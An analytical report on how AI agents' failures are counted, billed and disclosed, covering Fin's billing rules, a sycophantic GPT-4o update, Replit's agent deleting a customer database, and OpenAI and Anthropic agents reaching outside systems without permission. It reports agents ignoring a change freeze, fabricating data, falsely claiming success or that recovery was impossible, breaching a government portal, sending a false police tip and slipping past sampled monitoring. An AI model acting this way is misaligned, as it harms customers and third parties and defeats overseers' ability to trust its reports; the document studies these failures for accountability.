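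According to bosbeest, Intercom designed the rule this way because a business could otherwise avoid the fee by interrupting after every correct answer. That problem is real, but the rule gives staff a reason to let a customer try the wrong fix before stepping in. An Intercom employee agreed in the thread that stepping in should count as good judgement. Fin's billing rules still treat a conversation as resolved if a colleague joins after Fin has answered and before the customer has asked for more help.

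### What an audit would change

The furniture shop could check a random sample of 100 of the 720 conversations that Fin billed. If it found 17 failures, it could be 95% confident that between roughly 10% and 24% of the billed conversations had failed, or about 70 to 170. Its estimate of the resolution rate would fall from 72% to about 60%.

Sampling only the 470 billed conversations that ended without a customer's reply would work better, because those in which the customer confirmed success need less checking. If a sample of 100 contained about 26 failures, the estimated total among the 470 would be between 85 and 160.

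A transcript alone can't show whether a customer who left after a clear answer about delivery times was satisfied or bought a sofa elsewhere. A participant in evidueMaker's thread suggested matching each resolved conversation with the same customer's calls and emails over the next 72 hours, then over seven days, and reading a sample of the matches to exclude contacts about new problems. At the furniture shop, this would find up to 60 of the 120 silent failures. The other 60 customers gave up, so the shop would have to contact them and ask.

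The audit would benefit the shop mainly by showing which questions the agent answers badly. Refunds would not cover the cost, because checking 100 conversations at five minutes each takes more than eight hours of staff time, and Fin charged only $118.80 for all the silent failures that month. A business that sees an audit only as a way to check its invoice will probably skip it, leaving the failures recorded as successes.

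Businesses also need to know which conversations they paid for. A participant in bosbeest's thread, who had built a tool for checking Fin's bills, complained that no invoice listed these conversations. The participant suggested exporting a month's conversations and counting those in which staff had replied after Fin's last answer. In May 2026 Zendesk added a table showing each ticket it had counted as a resolution (Zendesk, 2026). According to Raje, Salesforce will produce transcripts and counts in a dispute to show that it applied its rules correctly, but that would not help a business that objects to the rules themselves.

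### Which failures a vendor gains by fixing

The vendors argue that payment by result gives them a reason to improve their agents. Salesforce also sells a plan that costs $2 per conversation, under which the furniture shop would pay $2,000 for 1,000 conversations whether or not the conversations helped anyone. Under Fin's plan, its maker earns nothing from the 250 customers who ask for a person. If Fin learned to solve 100 of those cases, its maker would earn another $99 a month from this shop. Similar gains across thousands of businesses would give the company a strong reason to find out why customers ask for a person.

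Under the same payment, the vendor has no immediate reason to fix silent failures, because it has already charged for them. It earns as much from an unhelpful answer that makes a customer leave as from a helpful one. Nothing published shows a vendor exploiting this, and a business that keeps losing customers may eventually cancel. But the vendor still has a much weaker incentive to fix failures that customers don't report than those they do.

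Vendors do have checks that cost them money. Fin doesn't charge when it detects frustration and brings in a person, or when it asks a clarifying question and the customer never answers. If the customer returns to the conversation, Fin reverses the charge, even in a later billing period. Salesforce charges nothing for resolutions in a test environment (*Flex Credits Rate Card*, 2026), so a business can try difficult questions on the agent before customers use it.

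Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) also lets a new customer that pays for at least 250 conversations ask for its money back within 90 days, up to $1 million. The first three months therefore resemble a trial in which Intercom bears much of the financial risk. The customer does not have to prove that the agent failed, so a business that is unhappy for reasons no metric captures can still ask for a refund.

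In a separate offer, the vendor promises high-volume customers $1 million if Fin resolves less than 65% of conversations. If that rate counts silence as success, as Fin's billing definition does, the furniture shop's agent would pass with 72%, although it helped only 60% of shoppers. A generous definition would then help the vendor avoid the payment as well as bill for more conversations.

Vendors know how to measure success more strictly. Salesforce counts an interaction on its help site as resolved if it ends without a handoff to a person, but it separately tracks satisfaction scores and customer-confirmed resolutions. It advertises that its agent has resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries there. The customer-confirmed rate would probably be much lower, partly because many satisfied customers don't reply, so it would understate how well the agent works. Publishing both rates would give buyers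 a lower and an upper estimate.

Few vendors publish enough to allow a comparison. Jovanović checked the public pages of 12 vendors in September 2026 and found that ten advertised a resolution figure, ranging from 60% to 98%. Only three of the ten defined a resolution, and none gave the number of conversations behind its percentage. Outlearn benefits from making its rivals' numbers look inflated, but it published its own denominator. It also calculated that it could advertise a rate of up to 94.3% if it counted every silent customer as a success.

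### A language model as the judge

Zendesk's check is the strictest of the three, but it works only if a language model can distinguish a solved problem from a confident reply. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested this with 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations involving airlines, shops and phone companies. The simulation's records showed whether each AI agent had completed its task. Agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those cases they ended by telling the customer the job was done.

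Five language models then judged a sample of the conversations. None achieved an area under the curve above 0.65 in separating false claims of success from true ones, whatever instructions Advani gave it, which is about as accurate as Epic's first sepsis model was at Michigan. The judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of success, but agents that wrongly claimed success wrote them too. A much simpler program that learned which words and phrases accompanied real failures reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

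The furniture example's assumption about Zendesk's check corresponds to an area under the curve of 0.70, slightly higher than Advani's results justify. However, Zendesk may use a better judge than the models Advani tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were no longer the strongest available by late 2026. Many of the simulated tasks also required a change to an account or a booking, whereas a shop's customers often need only information. Even an imperfect check is better than billing for every silent customer.

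False claims of success made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the phone-company tasks, where the simulated customer could also check and change things. A person whose phone still has no signal will say so at once, while someone waiting for a refund may not discover the problem for days. If that explains the difference, a lack of complaints is better evidence of success when customers can test the answer before the conversation ends.

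### Klarna and Air Canada

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna reported that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Customers rated it about as highly as human staff. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and the average time to resolve a problem fell from 11 minutes to under two. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profits that year.

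In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but AI continued to handle most inquiries.

Klarna's early figures and Siemiatkowski's later judgement can both be right. A satisfaction score includes only people who answer the survey, and good ratings on thousands of easy questions about payment dates can hide poor handling of a few disputed debts. The fall in repeat inquiries is harder to dismiss, because repeat inquiries should reveal some of the silent failures that a resolution rate misses. But they also fall when customers conclude that nobody will help them and stop getting in touch.

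Siemiatkowski's remark is unusually direct evidence that money affected the quality of an AI service, because he named cost as the reason. But he was talking about savings on staff, not revenue from the chatbot, and his remark isn't evidence that Klarna hid any failures.

An error by Air Canada's chatbot came to light because one customer kept evidence and pursued a small claim. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly said that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought tickets, applied and was refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers.

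The ruling describes no test of the chatbot's accuracy before the conversation. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and noted that the airline had provided no information about how it worked. The airline may have tested the chatbot but not presented the results. The conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably an older type of system.

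Under Fin's current rules, Moffatt's conversation would have counted as a success. The chatbot answered the question, and a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask for more help. Moffatt later complained by other means, but that would not have reversed the charge. A reviewer who knew the airline's fare policy could have caught the error in an audit of transcripts.

### How businesses test the agents they deploy

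Klarna's list of measures seems to have been longer than most. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 development teams and a survey of hundreds of developers, 86 of whom worked on agents in pilot or full use. Developers relied mainly on people to evaluate 74% of these deployed agents. Three-quarters of the teams used no formal benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) and relied on expert feedback or trials comparing two versions with users.

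Human checking makes sense for the systems in that study. Employees of the business made up 52% of the main user groups and outside customers 40%, and an employee who knows the subject can correct a bad answer. Interviewed teams often released agents internally first for this reason. A customer asking a furniture shop about its returns policy can't check the answer in the same way. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and sought out successful projects, so the average business may test less carefully.

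*AlphaEval* (2026) includes a small survey of 27 companies that build AI products. Of these, 63% had little confidence that updating the underlying model improved their products. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating an agent, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. A business without its own criteria has little choice but to accept the vendor's resolution rate.

### OpenAI's flattering update

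A company can also collect far more feedback than a resolution rate provides and still mistake a failure for a success. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT was a mature consumer product rather than a business pilot, with about 500 million weekly users, some of them paying subscribers.

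OpenAI trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The scores came from several sources, and for this update OpenAI added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main source of scores, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and said each change had looked beneficial on its own.

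The finished model then went through several checks, described in the same account:

| Stage | What OpenAI learned or did |
|---|---|
| Offline tests | Results on skills and behaviour generally looked good, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| Expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none formally reported sycophancy |
| User trial | The small group who tried the model seemed to like it |
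| 24–25 April | OpenAI released the update to everyone |
| 27 April | It decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| 28 April | It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Before the launch, OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called that the wrong decision. The testers had no measurements to weigh against the trial's results. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mainly with malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide, not with a model that was too agreeable.

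The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that OpenAI had used in training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 replies go to people planning something unwise. The old model's replies oppose the plan, and 40% of these people approve. The new model's replies encourage it, and 80% approve. If approval of all other replies stays at 70%, the failure raises overall approval from 69.7% to 70.1%. A larger trial would only measure that increase more precisely.

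People noticed the problem quickly once everyone had the model. OpenAI acted after widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Users could describe what was wrong in words, which a thumbs-up button doesn't allow. OpenAI began the rollback four days after the release started, whereas Cruise kept its driverless cars running for more than three weeks. But restoring an old version of a chatbot is much easier than grounding a fleet, and OpenAI did not have to interrupt its service.

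### What the two accounts disclosed

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let more users test models before release. It did not mention that expert testers had expressed doubts or that it had launched the update anyway.

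OpenAI published the longer account on 2 May and disclosed both. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Without that account, outsiders could have seen that the model was sycophantic but not that the company had received a warning.

OpenAI also said it would start treating behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if user trials looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

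OpenAI's new rules set no score at which a launch must stop, so they depend on managers being willing to act on a tester's unease. A numerical threshold for sycophancy would be harder to ignore, but it would not have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Allowing qualitative warnings to block a launch at least covers problems that nobody has learned to measure yet.

### Approval data and a revenue motive

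OpenAI's accounts show that user approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. Neither account mentions subscriptions, sales or customer retention, so they do not show that revenue had any influence. A charity offering a free chatbot might also train it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, because they are plentiful and a thumbs-down often means the answer was bad.

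Approval is still connected to revenue, because people who like a chatbot are presumably more likely to use it and pay for it. The user trial included patterns of use as well as ratings, but OpenAI has not said which patterns it examined or how much weight it gave them. The published record shows that OpenAI had a commercial incentive to seek users' approval, but not that this incentive motivated its decisions.

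OpenAI quickly withdrew a model that its trial users had liked, which suggests that it was not simply maximising approval. But the model was attracting public criticism by then, so a company concerned only with revenue might have withdrawn it too.

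## Agent failures that hit customers and agent failures that hit third parties

An AI agent takes actions, such as running commands or filling in forms, as well as producing text. Its mistakes can therefore damage a customer's data or affect a website whose owner has never dealt with the company that runs the agent. If revenue shapes which failures companies attend to, we would expect them to deal with the customer's problem first.

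Three cases allow a rough comparison of how soon customers and third parties learn of agent failures. In July 2025, a coding agent sold by Replit deleted a paying customer's database. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government data portal without permission, and a month later an Anthropic agent sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website. Replit's customer knew about the failure almost at once, but the Australian agency and the police did not find out for more than 80 days.

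### Replit's customer

Replit sells a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for founders of software businesses, blogged on 12 July 2025 about trying it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). About nine days into the project, the agent deleted his live database despite a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

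Lemkin posted about the deletion on X on 18 July. The agent had also generated fake data and wrongly told him that recovery was impossible, according to SFist (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Lemkin had noticed the failure quickly but misjudged how bad it was because his information came from the system that had failed. Replit recovered the data, according to an article quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

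The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, refunded Lemkin and promised to separate the agent from live systems. The newsletter dated the deletion to the previous week, so Replit responded within about nine days of Lemkin's post. It is less clear when the promised separation reached every customer.

Replit had a commercial reason to respond quickly. Lemkin was asking in public how anyone could use the product for real work, and his readers were potential customers. A customer without an audience might have received a refund but no promise to change the product, and outsiders would probably never have known about the failure.

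### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI's agent, which was not working for a customer, gained access to non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the agent was an experimental model for internal use only, and its task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

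Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

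By 24 September the breach was public. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described it in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. The government was responsible for some of the delay after 10 September. Its staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready.

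OpenAI's first notice also made the breach sound milder than its later account did. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed "patient-level records, personal information or credentials". The later statement, quoted by Gibson, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more by then, but Services Australia started its investigation with an incomplete description. Like the regulators Cruise briefed, the agency depended on what the company had worked out so far or chose to tell it.

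In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company set up a local taskforce and named four Australian bodies whose sites its models had accessed. At one of the four, the models appear to have downloaded only public material. OpenAI also added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, as Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The government created its own taskforce and ordered a rapid review.

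### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam and never reached detectives. The police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

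The police replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, stressed that Anthropic had not informed the police for months. But Anthropic apparently didn't know about the tip for most of that time. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported a White House statement that the company had discovered a batch of past incidents in late September.

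That batch seems to have included 20 US visa applications, one from May and 19 from August. Anthropic told the State Department about them on 8 October. The department had processed none of them.

Anthropic published its report on 9 October, so the police had two days' notice and the State Department had one day's. The company may have planned its notices around the report instead of contacting each body as soon as it found a problem. It may also have needed the time to work out which sites its models had used.

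The White House said it expected "immediate and full transparency" towards the affected bodies and the public, but it did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some of the detail missing from the public record therefore protects third parties as well as Anthropic.

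Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact", but it still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing how it trains its models, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

### The dates side by side

| | Replit | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic and the Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
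| Failure | On or just before 18 July 2025 | 19 June 2026 | 18 July 2026 |
| Who detected it, and when | The customer, by 18 July | OpenAI, by 12 August | Anthropic, apparently in late September |
| Affected party learned of it | By 18 July | Email on 10 September, noticed on 11 September | 7 October |
| Public learned of it | 18 July | By 24 September | 9 October |
| Changed or suspended | Promise to separate the agent from live systems | New network restrictions and more monitoring | Live web access suspended for internal evaluations |

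The third party in Australia waited 83 days and the one in Philadelphia waited 81, but the two delays were split differently between finding the problem and reporting it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 to report it. If "late September" means the last ten days of the month, Anthropic took between 65 and 74 days to find the false tip and between 7 and 16 to report it. In both cases, most of the delay came before the company knew anything had happened.

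### Why detection took months

OpenAI and Anthropic found these failures by reviewing past records, not through routine monitoring. OpenAI began reviewing its earlier training and evaluation runs after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The review covered "billions" of runs, according to Information Age. OpenAI's disclosure of the incident led Anthropic to start checking its own records that month.

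In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A hypothetical company that reviews 5% of its transcripts has a 95% chance of missing a failure that appears in just one of them.

Reading every transcript is difficult too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained access to outsiders' systems. It disclosed these cases on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, about seven months after it happened, in a set of transcripts the search had left out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, in which a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review.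 Anthropic used Claude to read the flagged transcripts, which would take one person about 77 years at a minute each and 2,000 hours a year.

Anthropic said on 9 September that its wider search had found no other case of "similar or worse severity". The false tip was almost eight weeks old by then. The search may not have included that transcript, or it may have excluded the tip because a bogus web form is much less serious than a break-in. Either way, Anthropic did not find the tip with the definition it was using, much as the federal crash-reporting order did not cover Waymo's school bus violations.

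Services Australia had not noticed the breach, and the police had a false tip that looked like ordinary spam. Only the companies had the transcripts connecting these events to an AI model.

One piece of evidence suggests that Anthropic protected itself and its customers first. In April 2026 it began a company-wide security drive, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing development of most new features for a time. Among other things, the drive cut the number of accounts with access to customer data or to the files that make up its models. Anthropic says the work missed evaluations, which is where its models were reaching third parties' systems. That fits the idea that companies guard what earns them money. But the drive was mainly a defence against attackers, and Anthropic may not have expected its own tests to harm anyone. A company focused on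 immediate sales would also have been reluctant to pause product development.

### The weeks after detection

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the breach, a delay that weak monitoring and huge logs can't explain. The Information Age timeline has no entry between 12 August and 10 September, so it doesn't show the reason. OpenAI may have spent those weeks checking what the model had done, working through other affected organisations or waiting for its lawyers. It may also have delayed because it feared for its reputation.

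Lost sales from a failed pilot were not a factor in either case, because neither involved a pilot or a paying customer. OpenAI did not intend to release the model, and nobody had bought the work Claude was doing when it sent the tip. Long delays can therefore occur without any fares, fees or subscriptions directly at stake, which makes a long delay in a paid pilot weaker evidence that revenue caused the delay.

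Revenue could still have mattered indirectly. Both companies sell AI models to businesses, and a story about an agent breaking into a health agency's systems might put off future buyers. Concern about losing those buyers is hard to separate from ordinary embarrassment.

In the earlier model, p (the chance that outsiders find a failure on their own) was probably close to zero for the Medicare breach and the false tip, since neither affected body had noticed the failure. A company that weighed only the risk of exposure would have kept quiet, but both companies disclosed the failures. They may have seen honesty as a duty or feared that employees would talk. Outside scrutiny was also increasing. Anthropic discovered transcripts it had missed in its first search while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had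 reported a separate incident from its own tests of a Claude model on 4 August.

A business customer can also ask for a contract that obliges the vendor to report failures within a set time. The owner of an outside website has no such contract and has to rely on the vendor's goodwill or on any deadline set by law. OpenAI's use of a public tip-off address illustrates the difference, since a company that sells to an agency normally knows whom to call there.

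The companies also suspended different things than in the earlier cases. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and halted higher-risk parts of its training for several weeks. These pauses slowed its research but did not take a product away from paying customers. Cruise and Waymo faced a harder choice, since stopping their cars meant turning away passengers. Anthropic's readiness to pause tests is therefore weak evidence that it would pause a paid service.

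### Whether being a customer made the difference

In these three cases, the customer learned of the failure within hours or days, while the third parties took almost three months. But the failures were very different. Lemkin was almost certain to notice that his database had disappeared. Services Australia would probably have noticed the same day if OpenAI's agent had deleted the Medicare statistics, and Lemkin might never have known if Replit's agent had quietly copied his data and left the original alone.

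Cases from other industries help to separate the two factors:

| | Easy to notice | Hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customer | Replit's agent deletes Lemkin's database, and he posts about it | Air Canada's chatbot gives Jake Moffatt wrong advice, which he discovers when the airline refuses his claim |
| Third party | Waymo's cars pass school buses, and the buses' cameras record them | OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal, and OpenAI finds out up to 54 days later |

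In this small set of cases, detection depended more on how visible the failure was than on whether the person affected had paid. Payment may matter more for how the company responds. Replit promised to change its product within days, whereas Waymo refused to keep its cars off Austin's roads during school travel hours, though it did fix one cause of the violations. However, a refund and a software change cost much less than giving up rush-hour service, so this comparison is not a fair test either.

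Three cases are also too few to estimate a rate. If being a customer made no difference, there would still be a one-in-three chance that the one customer was the first to find out.

How the cases became known also skews the comparison. The Replit deletion is public because Lemkin publicized it. Customers who noticed a problem late, or settled it privately, are missing from the comparison, so customers appear to detect failures faster than they do. The third-party cases are public because the companies searched their logs and reported what they found. Failures they haven't yet found have already gone undetected for longer, so typical delays for third parties may be longer than 80 days.

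Companies seem to have responded to public criticism regardless of who made it. Replit responded within about nine days of Lemkin's post, and OpenAI apologised less than a week after Albanese's rebuke became public. But Lemkin could draw on a large professional audience and Albanese on the United Nations. The owner of a small website that an agent had misused would have had neither, and might not even have known about the misuse.

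## Reporting rules that limit the operator's control of the record

Services Australia and the Philadelphia police learned of the failures that affected them when OpenAI and Anthropic decided to tell them. Several kinds of reporting rule could leave less to the operator's discretion, but each addresses only some of the points at which a failure can be kept out of the public record, and each still leaves some decisions to the operator.

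| Rule | What it repairs | What the operator still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports with a fixed definition | Recording, disclosure, scope | How hard it looks for failures |
| Reports from users and third parties | Detection, capture | The logs that explain what went wrong |
| Confidential reports with legal protection | Recording, disclosure | Whether its staff feel free to report |
| Independent review of random samples | Detection, attribution | Which data it keeps |
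| Stopping rules agreed before launch | The decision to continue, not a filter | The count of failures, unless an outsider keeps it |

Users mostly report problems to the company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. Most complaints about an AI pilot would therefore reach the operator and might go no further. A third party may not know which company to complain to.

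### What California and the EU require

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs reach. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

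- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must help to make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.
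- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A California State Assembly committee analysis incorrectly described the 15 days as running from the incident. Because the period starts at discovery, the weeks OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach would not have counted, and a company that searches its logs less often has more time to report after an incident. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

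The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident", for a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

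Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. If they are delayed, Article 73 would cover few systems until then. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separately been required to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

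### The missed gas leak under both laws

Suppose the company selling the phone assistant from the earlier example runs paid pilots in Sacramento and Dublin. The table shows what it would have to report if the assistant mistook a gas leak for a plumbing job.

| Outcome | California | EU, if the assistant counts as high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant opens the windows and comes to no harm | No report | No report |
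| The assistant mishandles eleven gas calls in a month, all without injury | No report | No report |
| An explosion leaves the tenant with severe burns | No report | Report within 15 days |
| An explosion kills 60 people | No report | Report within 10 days |

The company probably built its assistant on someone else's model, so California's law would not apply. Even if the company had trained a frontier model itself, the explosion that killed 60 people would fall outside the law's definition, because misunderstanding a phone call is not making a weapon, committing a crime or evading control.

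The EU result depends on how the company classifies its product. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, but the company could argue that its assistant is for booking plumbers. The company also has the recordings, so it would judge whether the call contributed to the explosion. Even when a report is mandatory, the operator does much of the attribution.

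California's legislators wrote SB 53 for catastrophes, so it does not cover a missed repair call. It also did not cover a case much closer to its purpose. When OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

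The state has since sought the details by other means. The attorney general opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*), then sued the company in November (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concluded that California still needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Eight days later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended wider incident reporting, continuing independent oversight and a state power to order emergency shutdowns, but these recommendations are not yet law. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois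 have also passed frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting.

### Waiting for confirmed harm

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They applied it to ten incidents, asking at which step each would have triggered a response and on what evidence. They also varied details to see when the answer changed. Five incidents led to escalation, two to a lesser alert and three to no action.

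The researchers then compared their flowchart with the laws as they stood in April 2026 and found that both the EU and California mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. In California's law, the only exception is the clause on deception, which applies without confirmed harm. But the company that sees a dangerous event often can't see the harm that follows. A developer may learn that someone has stolen its model's weights, or that the model has helped a user with a biological weapon, but any injury happens later and somewhere else. The hospital that treats the victims knows nothing about the model. Neither has enough information to recognise a reportable incident, so the developer may never file a report.

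Public health rules differ for the most dangerous diseases, and a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would treat an AI event the same way if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the risk and the resulting harm.

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If that ratio held for an assistant that mishandled eleven gas calls a month, a rule that required a report only after an injury would produce its first report after about 27 months on average, while a rule that required one after two failures with the same cause would produce it in about a week.

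Grouping failures by cause also matters when each one is minor. The chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A reviewer who saw only one image might rate the harm as moderate. EU rules already require financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

For ongoing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose reporting an abnormal rise above an agreed baseline, much as banks monitor fraud losses. A pilot could use the same method for mishandled emergency calls, provided the operator counts all the calls as well as the mishandled ones.

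The study provides stronger evidence about the wording of the laws than about how many failures a better rule would catch. The researchers assessed its ten incidents with their own flowchart, and they accept that other assessors might judge the incidents differently. They escalated five, including two that did not reach "severe" in any single category of harm, one of them the Grok case, but that they escalated by judging the harms together.

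### A mandatory definition written for investors

US securities filings are mandatory but cover only risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well that criterion captures harm from AI. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. A language model sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, and a second model and a human checked samples of its work. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident.

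For half of those incidents, 950, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. For another 99, it disclosed the type of risk only afterwards. Only 23 incidents were followed by a company revising an existing warning to refer to the technology, product or harm involved.

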